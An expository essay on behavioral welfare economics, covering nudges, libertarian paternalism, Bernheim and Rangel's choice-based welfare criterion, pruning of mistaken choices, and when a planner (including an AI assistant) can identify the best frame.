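# Behavioral welfare economics, nudging and the benevolent AI planner

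## Background: a planner who corrects people's mistakes

Behavioral welfare economics studies how to judge what is good for people who make inconsistent choices. Welfare economists compare policies by how well off they leave people, and have mostly inferred this from people's choices. For example, someone who takes an apple when a pear costs the same is presumably better off with the apple. Behavioral economists, who use psychology to study how people decide, have since documented many cases in which people choose differently between the same options for reasons that seem irrelevant to their interests. In these cases, people's choices alone do not show what is good for them.

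Much of the writing on this problem advises a planner, someone who shapes the conditions in which other people choose and aims to make them better off. The planner may be a government, a firm or an AI system. It works through choice architecture, which is how options are presented, including their order, labels and wording, and the default that applies if a person doesn't choose. A nudge is a change in choice architecture that shifts behavior without removing options or materially changing prices. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein coined the term "libertarian paternalism" for the view that planners may steer people for their own good if people stay free to choose otherwise.

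### Why economists trust choices

Sunstein (2020), in *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, sets out three premises that the economist B. Douglas Bernheim identifies behind the standard approach: each person is the best judge of their own well-being; coherent, stable preferences govern those judgments; and preferences guide choices, because people who choose are trying to benefit themselves. If all three hold, an economist can infer a person's preferences from their choices, and what was good for them from those preferences, without a theory of the good life.

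The premise about judgment rests mainly on information, because people know how things feel to them and outsiders can only guess. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* that those who overrule an individual act on general presumptions, which may be false or may not fit the case, and Friedrich Hayek made a similar argument from the ignorance of social planners. Bernheim adds that a person's views about their own life come first because it is their life. Proof that people choose badly would defeat the argument from information but not Bernheim's, which is about respect. Sunstein finds the argument from information plausible as a general rule but thinks behavioral findings have badly damaged it, partly because people have to predict how an option will feel later, and knowing how they feel now is not enough for that.

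The premise about coherent preferences has an exact content in the theory of choice. Write x ≽ y for "this person likes x at least as much as y". Economists then need three properties:

- Completeness: for any two options, x ≽ y or y ≽ x, or both if the person is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if x ≽ y and y ≽ z, then x ≽ z.
- Context independence: the ranking of x and y stays the same when only the frame changes. A frame is a feature of the choice situation that can affect the choice but that the planner treats as irrelevant to welfare.

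With a finite set of options, completeness and transitivity let an economist assign a number u(x) to every option so that u(x) ≥ u(y) exactly when x ≽ y. If completeness fails, the planner has no ranking for some pairs of options. If transitivity fails, there may be no best option, as when someone prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. Context independence guarantees that the number depends only on the option. Without it, the economist has only u(x, f), where f is the frame, and the planner may get contradictory rankings under different frames.

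Reason may require these properties, or economists may merely find them convenient. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, discuss the view of the philosopher Daniel Hausman, who defines a preference as a ranking that takes into account everything the person considers relevant. On that definition, transitivity follows from the logic of comparison: if x is more valuable than y all things considered, and y more valuable than z, then x is more valuable than z. Hausman claims less for completeness, which has to hold only if preferences are to determine every choice. Context independence excludes factors that ought to be irrelevant, so somebody has to decide which factors those are.

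### Mugs and snacks

Infante and colleagues use two experiments to show how context independence fails. Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler reported the first in 1990. They randomly assigned students to separate groups. Students in one group said, for each of a range of sums, whether they would take the money or a coffee mug. Students in another group were given a mug to keep and then said, for each of the same sums, whether they would sell it back. Students in both groups would leave with either a mug or cash, so they faced the same options. The median valuation was $7.12 among the sellers and $3.12 among the choosers. No individual student contradicted themselves, because each saw only one version. Random assignment makes it reasonable to attribute the gap to the frame rather than to a difference in how much the groups liked mugs.

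The usual explanation is that losses weigh more on people's minds than gains of the same size, and sellers think about losing a mug while choosers think about gaining one. Having already been given the mug doesn't seem like a good reason to value it at more than twice as much. But the explanation doesn't identify the right price. Sellers may be clinging to something worth about $3 to them, or choosers may be failing to notice how much they would enjoy owning it. If a planner has to decide whether to hand out mugs or five-dollar bills, the median seller would prefer the mug and the median chooser the money, so these preferences don't settle the planner's choice.

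In the other experiment, from 1998, Read and van Leeuwen offered workers a free snack to be delivered a week later, with apples and Mars bars among the options. They independently varied the times of choosing and delivery (after lunch or late afternoon), which made four treatments. For a given delivery time, workers who chose in the late afternoon, when most people are hungrier, were more likely to pick an unhealthy snack. Being hungry now makes it easier to imagine being hungry next week. The workers already knew the snacks and how appetite changes through the day, so the time at which they chose gave them no good reason to want a different snack a week later.

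The experiment does not support the conclusion that the hungry workers were the ones who got it wrong. A hungry person may overrate how welcome a Mars bar will be at five o'clock, but someone who has just eaten lunch may just as easily underrate it. A planner who favors the apple is relying on a view about health that may well be correct but does not come from the workers' choices.

The difficulty is not special to moods or to gifts. A pair of choices that Leonard Savage discussed in 1954, a version of what economists call the Allais paradox, has the same structure. In one situation people choose between $500,000 for certain and a gamble that pays $2,500,000 with probability 0.10, $500,000 with probability 0.89 and nothing with probability 0.01. In another they choose between an 11 percent chance of $500,000 and a 10 percent chance of $2,500,000. Many people take the certain sum in the first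 situation and the larger prize in the second. Under expected utility theory, in which a person weights the utility u of each prize by its probability, taking the certain sum implies

0.11 · u($500,000) > 0.10 · u($2,500,000) + 0.01 · u($0)

once 0.89 · u($500,000) comes off both sides. Going for the larger prize in the other situation implies the same inequality with the sign reversed. No single utility function can produce both choices, and yet the theory gives a planner no grounds for correcting one of them and not the other.

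Some mistakes are much easier to identify. When energy suppliers sell an identical product under complicated tariffs, consumers often fail to buy from the cheapest supplier, and Infante and colleagues accept that "mistake" is a reasonable word for this. In a similar example from Bernheim, a woman who prefers apples picks a red box, not knowing that it holds a pear and that the apple is in the yellow one. In both cases, anyone can check the choice against a fact outside the chooser's head, either a price or the contents of a box, whereas the mug and Mars bar examples involve no such fact.

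### The cafeteria

Thaler and Sunstein argued that a planner has to act anyway. *Libertarian Paternalism* (Thaler and Sunstein 2003) describes a cafeteria director who discovers that the order of the food influences what customers take. She could arrange it to make them best off, at random, or to make them as obese as possible. A longer article from the same year, *Libertarian Paternalism Is Not An Oxymoron* (Sunstein and Thaler 2003), adds the option that an opponent of paternalism would want, which is to give customers what they would choose on their own. Sunstein and Thaler reply that if the arrangement significantly affects what customers select, there is no such thing as what they would choose on their own. Customers' true preferences, the consistent ones assumed to underlie their choices, "do not formally exist".

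In *Nudge* (Thaler and Sunstein, 2008), the director is now called Carolyn and runs hundreds of school cafeterias. Her friends suggest two further aims, maximizing profits and maximizing bribes from suppliers.

1. The food has to stand in some order.
2. The order affects what the students eat.
3. So Carolyn will influence what they eat, whatever she does.
4. Random placement would leave some students with worse diets for no reason, "what they would choose anyway" has no clear meaning, and profits or bribes are poor reasons to make children less healthy.
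5. So she should pick the order that leaves the students best off.

Carolyn is fictional, and so is her discovery that rearranging the food changes consumption of many items by as much as 25 percent. The real evidence in the 2003 articles concerns defaults. Madrian and Shea found that when an employer enrolled new staff in a retirement savings plan automatically but let them opt out, initial participation rose from 49 to 86 percent. Sunstein and Thaler argue that an employer who requires every employee to decide is still influencing the outcome. Enrollment under required choice falls between the opt-in and automatic figures, and the requirement overrides employees who would prefer not to choose.

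Thaler and Sunstein changed what they meant by "best off". In the shorter 2003 article, they wanted it measured "as objectively as possible". In *Nudge*, they call a policy paternalistic if it tries to influence choices so as to make choosers better off, "as judged by themselves". That phrase became their welfare criterion, the rule by which a planner decides which outcome is better for a person. The economist Robert Sugden, one of their most persistent critics, reads it literally, so that the judge is the person being nudged, not the planner. Thaler and Sunstein add that bad decisions are those people would not have made with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control.

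Sunstein (2017), in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, later explained that he and Thaler accept the charge of paternalism, and that the criterion limits what a paternalist may aim at. The model is a satellite navigation device, which helps drivers find the way to a destination they have chosen. The criterion works in many cases, such as that of a man with heart disease who wants to take his pills, forgets, and is glad of the text messages his doctor sends. It works less well when the default affects what a person likes. Suppose Mary's employer enrolls her by default in a cheap health plan with thin coverage, and she likes it and stays. She would also have liked and kept an expensive plan with generous coverage if that had been the default. The criterion rules out any plan she would resent, but it doesn't determine which of these two is better for her, and Sunstein concedes that a planner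 then has to inquire into her welfare some other way.

This concession matters because the cafeteria customers were supposed to be people like Mary, with no settled preference until they see the counter. So the criterion gives the least guidance in the cases where the argument for steering looked strongest. Infante and colleagues read Thaler and Sunstein as falling back on preference purification, which tries to reconstruct people's true preferences by removing the supposed effects of error from their observed choices. Infante and colleagues doubt that there are any true preferences to reconstruct.

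### Influence and aims

Even if the criterion had no problems, step 5 of the cafeteria argument would not follow from step 3. In *Libertarian paternalism, utilitarianism, and justice*, Kelly objects that Thaler and Sunstein conflate the claim that some influence is inevitable with the claim that the right response to this is paternalistic. Kelly accepts the first claim. But a director who arranges the food to maximize bribes also influences her customers, and she is not trying to benefit them.

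Kelly also rejects the weaker claim, which Thaler and Sunstein may intend, that any decent planner will end up a paternalist. In another cafeteria example, a director in Ohio can put one dish at the front of the line. Greens with Chilean sea bass would be better for her customers' health, but egg salad from a nearby farm would be better for the environment and, Kelly stipulates, for people overall. If she features the egg salad, she means well and leaves every option open, but she is not acting for the good of the people in the line. She can use research on framing to predict how much the front spot will affect their choices, but not to decide which dish she should steer them toward.

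Critics of nudging also distinguish between environments that somebody designed to affect behavior and environments that nobody did. They argue that people's actions depend on another person's will only in the designed ones. Ivanković and Moles (2025), in *The inevitability argument for choice architecture and the evidence-based view*, agree that neither paternalism nor nudging is inevitable, and they regard the inevitability of influence as true but trivial. But they think this distinction disappears once the planner can predict reliably. Suppose customers protest and Carolyn loses her job, and a skeleton staff who don't know how layout affects choices happen to lay out the food almost exactly as she did. Her equally expert successor, James, sees what the layout will do and happily leaves it alone. For someone who knows what each arrangement will do, leaving things as they are is also a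 choice of outcome, so it is difficult to say what complaint a customer could have against Carolyn but not against James.

The argument works, but only for planners with good forecasts, as Ivanković and Moles say. Their Naïve Bill, a week into his training, knows the effect of just one arrangement, and customers can reasonably object when he tries it out on them. How many real planners resemble Carolyn more than Bill is an empirical question. The conclusion, that a layout is no better because nobody designed it, applies equally to a planner who cares about profits and one who cares about health.

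Not everything that libertarian paternalists want to do is inevitable, either. Thaler and Sunstein consider moving the desserts to a separate location, so that diners have to get up again to fetch one. The planner could leave the desserts where they are. Thaler and Sunstein defend the move by arguing that some diners would welcome help in resisting temptation, which is a claim about those diners' welfare and needs its own evidence.

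### Three camps

People who accept the behavioral findings still disagree about what planners may do with them. Sunstein (2026), in *Paternalism after behavioral economics*, sorts them into three camps and asks when each camp's approach is best for welfare. Coercive paternalists favor mandates and bans. They think the findings undermine Mill's principle that society may use power over people against their will only to prevent harm to others, and their case is strongest when all or most choosers err. Libertarian paternalists prefer warnings, reminders, labels and automatic enrollment. These often have the advantage when people differ, because those whom the default does not suit can opt out. Antipaternalists accept at most efforts to "boost" people's ability to choose well, which makes good sense when choosers differ, are well informed and are free of bias. Sunstein is a libertarian paternalist.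 An antipaternalist who puts autonomy first would not agree to settle the matter on welfare grounds.

At about the same time as Thaler and Sunstein's articles, *Regulation for Conservatives* (Camerer, Issacharoff and colleagues, 2003) proposed asymmetric paternalism, a test for individual policies. A regulation passes if it benefits people who would otherwise decide badly and does little or no harm to people who decide well.

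The planner in these arguments is usually an official, an employer or a cafeteria director, but it might now be an AI system. In *The Storrs Lectures*, Sunstein (2013) already counted computers and websites among the places where people meet choice architecture, and he expected technological help with people's errors to become more personalized. An AI assistant asked about pension plans has to mention one first and choose words to describe each, so it faces Carolyn's problem in every answer. This is true even if nobody built it as what Sunstein now calls a choice engine, an AI system that helps people choose by supplying information and correcting biases. The assistant can also arrange the options differently for each person, while a cafeteria has one counter for everybody.

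## Judging welfare from choices alone

When two of a person's choices conflict and nobody can say which was the mistake, a planner can still rely on the choices that don't conflict. *Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2008) turned this idea into a formal method. The planner needs to know only what a person would choose in each situation, and the method makes no claim about what people want deep down or why frames affect them.

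### Unambiguous choice

A choice situation, written (X, f), is a set X of available options together with a frame f. The planner collects the situations from which to take guidance. For now, suppose the collection includes all of them. Then, for any two options x and y:

x P* y if the person never chooses y, in any situation in the collection, when x is also available.

Bernheim and Rangel say that x is "unambiguously chosen" over y, written x P* y, if the person never picks y when x is available. The person may still sometimes pick a third option over x. If someone's choices are fully consistent, P* is the same ranking that economists already infer from choices; otherwise, it leaves some pairs of options unranked.

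A ranking that ran in a circle would be useless to a planner, because every option in the circle would be worse than another. P* never runs in a circle. Suppose that a P* b, b P* c and c P* a, and that the person faces all three options. Then a's availability rules out choosing b, b's rules out c, and c's rules out a. But the person has to choose something, so the circle is impossible. The same argument works for a circle of any length. It requires the planner to know what the person would do when facing all the options at once, so Bernheim and Rangel assume that the collection contains at least one situation for every finite set of options.

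P* need not be transitive, however. Someone might choose an apple over a pear, a pear over a banana and a banana over an apple, but choose the apple when all three are available. This person never chooses a pear when there is an apple, or a banana when there is a pear, so apple P* pear and pear P* banana. But they chose the banana when the only alternative was the apple, so apple P* banana is false. Replacing the banana with a pear is an improvement, and so is replacing the pear with an apple, but replacing the banana directly with an apple is not. Still, a series of such improvements never leaves the person with something unambiguously worse than what they started with.

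Bernheim and Rangel also prove that P* is the most discerning criterion that never overrules choice. A criterion overrules choice if it ranks some available option above one that the person chose. By definition, P* never does this, and neither does a criterion that ranks nothing. But any criterion that puts x above y where P* does not must overrule a choice, because there is some situation in which the person chose y although x was available. So a planner who wants more rankings than P* provides has to reject at least one of the person's choices.

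This deference can leave many options tied for best. In an example that Bernheim and Rangel base loosely on an experiment by Iyengar and Lepper, a shopper takes strawberry jam whenever there is only one other flavor, but walks away with nothing when there are thirty. Walking away may be best because the shopper chose it. Strawberry may also be best, because the shopper picks it over every alternative when the decision is less overwhelming, so neither option beats the other under P*.

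### The price of a mug

Suppose the median valuations in the mug experiment, $7.12 for sellers and $3.12 for choosers, were one person's valuations in two frames. In both frames, this person takes the mug over any sum below $3.12 and takes any sum above $7.12 over the mug, so the mug is unambiguously better than the smaller sums and unambiguously worse than the larger ones. For sums between the two valuations, they keep the mug as a seller but take the money as a chooser, so P* ranks neither above the other.

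Here $6 is better than $5, but P* does not rank either sum against the mug. This gap differs from indifference, because if the person were indifferent between the mug and $5, $6 would be better than the mug.

Bernheim (2016), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, shows how to put such a range into a cost-benefit calculation. Suppose a person acts as if maximizing y + U(x, f), where y is money and x is everything else they consume. In frame f, the value to them of moving from (x₀, y₀) to (x₁, y₁) is

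v(f) = (y₁ − y₀) + U(x₁, f) − U(x₀, f).

The planner calculates v(f) for every frame and keeps the lowest and highest values. For a free mug, these are $3.12 and $7.12. A giveaway is therefore beneficial if it costs $2 a mug and harmful if it costs $8, but at $5 the planner cannot tell. If the two frames gave almost the same value, the range would be narrow and the result would be close to that of standard welfare economics.

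### Options and frames

Judging welfare from choices alone requires someone to decide first which features of a situation belong to the option and which belong to the frame. A planner could remove every contradiction between a person's choices by describing the options in more detail, so that "a mug I already own" and "a mug I could have" become different goods. But if the descriptions included every feature of a situation, each option would appear in only one situation, and people's choices there would offer no guidance about any other.

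Bernheim and Rangel suggest imagining that the planner makes the decision in the person's place, to test whether a feature is part of the option or the frame. A car's color is the same whoever picks the car, so it is part of the option. A feature that concerns the act of choosing changes when the planner takes over, because it refers to whoever is choosing, so the planner should treat it as part of the frame. In the snack experiment, a worker will be just as hungry when the snack arrives whether the worker or a planner ordered it, but the worker's hunger while ordering is part of the frame because it affects the outcome only through the worker's own choice.

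The test assumes that choosing matters to people only because of what they get. Bernheim's 2008 lecture *Behavioral Welfare Economics* gives a counterexample in which a man splits a cash prize equally with a partner because he would feel guilty about keeping it all. He might be happier if someone else imposed an unequal split in his favor, but no choice of his could reveal this. Even if he could choose to have it imposed, he would still be responsible for the result and might still choose the equal split. A planner who copies his choices could therefore make him worse off.

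Bernheim (2016) accepts this risk because he sees no way to get usable guidance from choices that is less problematic. Bernheim and Rangel also let analysts draw the line elsewhere, since P* can be applied wherever they draw it. If two analysts then disagree about a policy, they can at least see that they disagree about what counts as a frame.

### Present bias

Present bias is the tendency to overweight the immediate moment. In the usual model, a person at time t picks the plan with the highest value of

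U_t = u(c_t) + β[δu(c_{t+1}) + δ²u(c_{t+2}) + …],

where u(c) is the utility of consuming c. The factor δ is an ordinary discount for delay. The factor β, which is below 1, is an extra discount on everything that is not happening now.

Suppose β is 0.5 and δ is close enough to 1 to ignore. A person can have a reward worth 10 on Tuesday or one worth 15 on Wednesday. On Monday both are in the future, so they count as 5 and 7.5, and the person plans to wait. On Tuesday the smaller reward is immediate and counts as 10 against 7.5, so the person takes it. The date of choice is part of the frame under the delegation test, because it is the date on which this person chooses. Monday's choice therefore conflicts with Tuesday's, and P* doesn't rank the two rewards.

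Many economists favor Monday's choice. They set β aside and judge welfare by δ alone, which they call the long-run criterion. They reason that a person choosing in advance is not exposed to temptation. But Bernheim and Rangel point out that one could also argue that people appreciate a reward properly only when it is in front of them and overthink it from a distance. Both accounts fit the same choices, so choice data cannot show which choices should count. Bernheim adds that people on their deathbeds do not wish they had spent more time at the office, and he wonders whether the economists who favor the long-run criterion are just "successful workaholics" who want everyone to be like them. The jibe doesn't refute the criterion, but it is a fair warning about the term "present bias", which assumes that Tuesday's choice is the mistake.

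The planner might ask the person which of the two choices should count. But the person would have to answer on Monday or earlier, so the answer would be one more choice made at a distance. Going by the choice the person makes most often is no better. The person would choose to wait on many days before Tuesday, but people may in practice face more choices about immediate rewards than about distant ones. The most frequent choice may also not be the best one, because the circumstances in which someone chooses best may be rare.

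P* has even less to offer over long periods. Bernheim and Rangel work out when one lifetime plan, C′, is unambiguously better than another, C″, if the planner counts every way of choosing, including decisions made in stages. Setting the utility of zero consumption at 0, the condition is

W₁(C′) > U₁(C″), where W₁(C) = u(c₁) + βδu(c₂) + (βδ)²u(c₃) + ….

W₁ applies the factor β again in every period, because someone who decides in stages can give in to a new temptation at each stage. If the periods are days and β is 0.95, a benefit 30 days away has a weight of about 0.21 in W₁ and 0.95 in U₁. If two plans pay off only on that day, P* ranks one above the other only if it provides more than four times the utility. Bernheim and Rangel conclude that the criterion may be informative about short-term procrastination but not about retirement.

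Bernheim and Rangel also consider counting only decisions in which the person commits to a whole plan at once. The best plan is then the one the person would commit to at the start, which is close to the long-run criterion if the first period is short. The starting perspective takes priority partly because nobody can choose their past consumption, so there is no evidence of how people would later want to change it. The argument for ignoring decisions made in stages is that they do not reflect a single coherent point of view. Bernheim and Rangel admit that this argument is hard to apply generally, because any single choice is coherent on its own.

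### Pruning

P* has another limitation that is important for nudging. Suppose a nudge moves someone from x₀, their choice in the old frame, to x₁, their choice in the new one, and changes nothing else. In the old frame they chose x₀ although x₁ was available, so v is zero or negative there. In the new frame they did the reverse, so v is zero or positive. The range of values therefore always includes zero. If Carolyn, the cafeteria director, counts every choice her customers would make, she can never use P* to show that one arrangement of the food is better for them than another.

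To get an answer she has to prune, or discard choices that are unfit to guide a planner. Removing a situation from the collection preserves every ranking in P* and may add new ones. Bernheim and Rangel would discard choices in which the person misperceived the options. They imagine someone who chooses x when a speaker describes the options aloud and y when part of the description is in writing. If the room was too dark to read in, the planner should go by the choice of x. Real cases include American visitors to Britain who look left and step in front of traffic coming from the right. For young children and people with dementia, pruning may leave too few choices to work with. Bernheim and Rangel would fill the gaps with the choices of similar people whose decision-making is sound, and they accept that this is paternalism.

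In Bernheim's 2016 article, the planner first prunes the data to the choices that merit deference, then applies P* to the remaining choices, even if they conflict. Bernheim separates judgments about outcomes people value for their own sake from judgments about the means to those outcomes, and argues that behavioral research has discredited only some judgments about means. He also regards true preferences as a fiction. In his view, people weigh the different aspects of their lives only when they have to, and the weights may depend on the circumstances. If so, two conflicting choices may both be sound, and a planner can't assume that at least one is an error.

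Economists often define a mistake as a choice that conflicts with true preferences, and then infer true preferences from choices that are not mistakes. Bernheim avoids this circle by defining a mistake without mentioning preferences. A choice is a mistake if it meets two conditions:

- The person misunderstood the options or their consequences, given the information available to them.
- There was another option that the person would have chosen over this one without the misunderstanding.

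Both conditions are necessary. Someone who picks a box of pears thinking it holds bananas has misunderstood what is in it, but she has still made the right choice if the other box holds apples and she likes pears better.

Bernheim suggests several ways to detect misunderstanding. A planner can test whether people grasp a concept the decision depends on, such as compound interest. Research on attention, memory and learning can show where people tend to miss facts. For example, eye-tracking might reveal that they skip the lower items on a list. The planner can also ask factual questions about the decision, such as what the person thinks is in the box. Statements made afterward are evidence of misunderstanding if they identify a false belief ("I thought there were bananas"), but regret alone is not, because a person may see things differently later.

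An experiment by Bernheim, Sandro Ambuehl and Annamaria Lusardi applies the test of concepts. They asked people to value pairs of investments, such as $10 growing at 6 percent a day, compounded, for 15 days, and a promise of $24 in 15 days. The two are worth the same, apart from rounding. If someone values them differently and fails a test on compound interest, the planner discards their valuation of the compound investment and keeps their valuation of the $24 promise. The gap between the valuations is the most that this person could lose by misjudging the compound investment. Lessons on compound interest improved people's knowledge and moved their valuations in the right direction on average. But the lessons did not raise welfare overall, because people responded to the motivational parts rather than the substance and raised their valuations indiscriminately. The lessons would have looked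 successful if judged by test scores or average behavior.

Bernheim sets a strict standard of proof for calling a choice a mistake. Raj Chetty, Adam Looney and Kory Kroft found that shoppers buy less when price tags include sales tax, and treated purchases under the ordinary tags as mistakes. Bernheim objects that their own survey showed shoppers knew about the tax. The shoppers may have forgotten it when they picked up the goods, but he wants evidence that they did. The new tags may instead have changed what shoppers were thinking about, for instance by reminding them that some of their money would go to the government.

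Where the evidence is good enough, a planner can approve a nudge without relying on personal views about how people should live. Bernheim imagines Norman, who knows little about finance. Norman saves nothing if the government leaves him alone, and 10 percent of his income after seeing advertisements with happy retirees on cruise ships. The advertisements contain no information, so he misunderstands his options either way, and the planner discards both choices. If an adviser explained the consequences without recommending a choice, Norman would save 8 percent, and he would choose 10 percent over zero if those were his only options. So if the planner can't provide everyone with an adviser, the advertisements are the next best option. The weak point is that the planner has to know what Norman would choose after advice he never received. Bernheim acknowledges that the planner will often have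 to extrapolate from simpler choices.

### Where value judgments enter

The method looks neutral because the planner only counts choices, but deciding which choices to count takes judgment. Lecouteux and Mitrouchev (2026), in *Inferring welfare from inconsistent choices*, argue that economists should state the values behind such decisions. They distinguish three:

- Normative individualism: one option can be better for a person than another only if the person would choose it in at least one context, and must be better if they would choose it in every context.
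- Normative context-independence: what is better for a person does not vary with the context.
- Consumer sovereignty: whatever a person chooses in a context is better for them in that context.

When someone makes the same choices in every context, economists do not need to decide among individualism, context-independence and consumer sovereignty, because individualism implies the other two. Once choices vary with context, context-independence and consumer sovereignty become incompatible, and individualism does not settle the cases in which choices conflict. P* satisfies individualism but does not settle those cases either.

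Lecouteux and Mitrouchev stress that the theorist draws the line between relevant features and frames. For example, a voter may not mind that a candidate manipulates social media, while the theorist considers this a reason to vote against him. Lecouteux and Mitrouchev also complain that Bernheim has no clear theory of error, which makes it difficult to say whether drinking alcohol despite the health risks is a mistake. But Bernheim's definition implies that a drinker who understands the risks and drinks anyway is not making a mistake. This conclusion rests on the value judgment that false beliefs can disqualify a choice but unusual priorities cannot. That judgment is attractive in a liberal society, but people's choices do not establish it.

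Lecouteux and Mitrouchev would disqualify more choices than Bernheim. Under what they call consumer autonomy, a planner can't automatically defer to a choice if the person was unaware of an irrelevant feature that influenced it. Suppose one of Carolyn's customers knows what is in every dish but doesn't know that he tends to take whichever comes first. He understands his options, so by Bernheim's definition he has made no mistake, but under consumer autonomy his choice may not be a good guide to his welfare. A planner has to decide between these standards before looking at the data.

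### How often the method gives an answer

A planner can sometimes judge welfare even when people's choices conflict. Bernheim, Andrey Fradkin and Igor Popov studied default contribution rates in American workplace retirement plans. Workers behave as if opting out of the default were a very large burden. Some explanations treat this burden as real and others as largely an illusion. Counting it in full or heavily discounting it made surprisingly little difference to the welfare calculations, because only workers who opt out bear it, and for most of them it appears to be small. P* could be informative here because changing the default changes not only the frame but also which workers have to take the trouble to opt out.

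Pure framing effects are harder to resolve. If a planner can show that people in one frame misunderstood their options, pruning may resolve the conflict, as it does for the pedestrian and perhaps for Norman. But the seller and the chooser both understand what the mug is, and the person who gives in on Tuesday may know exactly what waiting until Wednesday would bring. In these cases there may be nothing to prune, and Bernheim thinks the honest course is to admit that the answer is ambiguous. That is reasonable advice for an economist writing an evaluation, but Carolyn still has to put the food in some order. If her customers understand what they are choosing, the method gives her no reason to prefer one order to another.

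## Inferring preferences from a model of people's mistakes

A planner can get more guidance from conflicting choices by assuming more about the people who make them. Suppose that each person has true preferences and that the planner knows the process that turns them into mistaken choices. The planner can then work backward from the choices to the preferences, and can sometimes tell which of two conflicting choices was the mistake, even when the person understood both options. Bernheim would reject the first assumption because he regards true preferences as a fiction.

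### Correcting beliefs and attitudes to risk

Infante and colleagues describe two versions of this method. In the version by the economists Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin, the mistakes are false beliefs. They assume that people prefer more money to less and a higher chance of winning to a lower one. These assumptions are enough to infer people's beliefs from their bets. Suppose a shopper would rather win $100 if a certain model of washing machine breaks down within a year than win $100 if a die lands on six. The shopper must think the machine has more than a one-in-six chance of breaking down in that time. If only one in fifty breaks down that soon, the shopper is mistaken, and the planner can work out whether the shopper would still buy an extended warranty after learning the correct figure.

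Han Bleichrodt, José Luis Pinto-Prades and Peter Wakker correct for how a patient weighs risks. In their example, a physician has to choose a treatment for an unconscious patient who once answered a survey about hypothetical gambles with her health. Her answers don't fit expected utility theory, which Bleichrodt and colleagues consider the right standard for decisions under risk. So they use prospect theory, which describes people as distorting probabilities and giving losses extra weight. The physician estimates both distortions from the patient's answers, removes them, and uses the remaining utilities to choose a treatment.

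Suppose the patient said that a 50 percent chance of full health, with death otherwise, would be exactly as good as living with a particular disability. If full health has a utility of 1 and death 0, her answer taken at face value gives life with the disability a utility of 0.5. But suppose her other answers imply that she treats a 50 percent chance as if it were 42 percent, so that the corrected utility is 0.42. If the physician can either leave her with the disability or try an operation with a 45 percent chance of full health, the operation is better by the corrected figures, though her own answer implies that she would refuse it.

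The correction helps her only if her caution was an error. If she dreads gambling with her life, the physician is overruling her attitude to risk because it doesn't fit a theory. Bleichrodt and colleagues would prefer to interview patients and let them reconsider inconsistent answers, and they offer the formula for when that is impossible. A planner could use the same procedure to settle the Allais choices, which expected utility theory cannot do alone. But the procedure assumes in advance that the distorted probabilities are at fault, not the theory.

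### When choices reveal the best frame

These two versions each rely on a particular theory of error. Benkert and Netzer (2015), in *Informational Requirements of Nudging*, ask more generally which theories of error would allow a planner to find the best nudge. In their framework, a person has a true preference ≽, which ranks a finite set of options without ties. A function d describes how frames distort it:

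in frame f, the person acts as if their preference were d(≽, f).

The planner knows d, perhaps from eye-tracking or browsing records, and can watch the person choose in various frames. In each frame, the planner sees the person choose from enough different subsets of the options to work out the whole ranking that the person acts on. Benkert and Netzer count all the choices in one frame as one observation. After each observation, the planner rules out every possible true preference that would not have led to that behavior. One frame is at least as good as another if the person chooses at least as well in it according to every preference that remains.

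Suppose one of Carolyn's cafeteria customers likes cake best, then apples, then bananas, then doughnuts. The customer is a satisficer, someone who takes the first acceptable option, and she finds only cake and apples acceptable. If the counter has neither, she looks over everything on it and takes what she likes best. Carolyn lays out the food in alphabetical order, so the customer takes an apple whenever there is one, even if there is cake further along. She acts as if she liked apples best, then cake, then bananas, then doughnuts.

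Because Carolyn knows how satisficers choose, she can infer that apples and cake are the two acceptable foods and that the customer prefers bananas to doughnuts. But she can't tell whether the customer prefers apples or cake, and this is the only thing she needs to know, because the favorite should come first. In every layout the customer takes whichever of the two she reaches first, so no amount of data will reveal the best order.

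Now suppose a shopper with the same tastes orders from a website that lists two foods on the first page of results and two on the second. If any food on the first page is in stock, he picks the best one available there and never looks at the second page. The frame is the pair of foods on the first page, and the best frame puts his two favorites there.

1. The planner starts with apples and bananas on the first page. The shopper acts as if his ranking were apple, banana, cake, doughnut. He compares foods correctly within a page, so he must prefer apples to bananas and cake to doughnuts. Six of the 24 possible rankings fit. Each food is among the top two in at least one of them, and none is in all of them.
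2. The planner then puts apples and doughnuts on the first page. The shopper acts as if his ranking were apple, doughnut, cake, banana, so he must prefer apples to doughnuts and cake to bananas.

Bananas and doughnuts are each worse than both apples and cake, so apples and cake belong on the first page. The planner still doesn't know whether the shopper prefers apples or cake, or how he ranks bananas and doughnuts, but doesn't need to. Benkert and Netzer prove that even with more products, a planner who picks the frames well never needs more than three observations of a shopper like this.

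Both customers tend to take what they see first. The shopper would choose better if he saw more, while the satisficer stops because she is content. This difference determines whether a planner can learn how to help, but the planner may not be able to detect it from sales figures alone.

### Frame cancellation

Benkert and Netzer prove that enough data will reveal a best frame exactly when enough data will reveal the person's true preference. They assume that every preference has at least one frame that leaves it undistorted. If two preferences lead to the same behavior in every frame, no data can separate them, so the data can reveal a best frame only if some frame is best for both. That frame would have to leave both preferences undistorted, because each has a frame that does so. No frame can leave both undistorted, because people with the two preferences would then behave differently in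 it.

Even without a best frame, a planner might hope to rule out some bad ones. This is impossible if d has the frame-cancellation property:

d(d(≽, f₁), f₂) = d(≽, f₂) for every preference ≽ and all frames f₁ and f₂.

The ranking that a person acts on in frame f₁ could be somebody else's true preference. Frame cancellation means that the two of them would behave identically in every frame. The planner therefore can't rule out that the person's behavior in f₁ was free of mistakes. If so, any frame that changes the behavior makes it worse. The same argument applies to every frame, so the planner can never show that one is worse than another.

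Satisficing has this property, and so does the habit of always taking the default when there are two options. A worker with this habit joins a pension plan if joining is the default and stays out if it is not. Workers with this habit make the same choices whether they want to join or stay out, however often the planner changes the default.

Even where true preferences can be identified, finding them may take a very large number of observations. There are n! ways to rank n options. Benkert and Netzer show that a planner can always arrange the observations so that each one rules out at least one ranking, so n! − 1 observations are enough. For four options this is 23, and for ten it is 3,628,799. They also construct a theory of error under which all n! − 1 observations are needed. In it, the planner learns from each frame only whether one particular ranking is the true one, as if guessing a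 password. The website example shows that real cases may need far fewer observations, but a planner can't count on this before knowing how people make mistakes.

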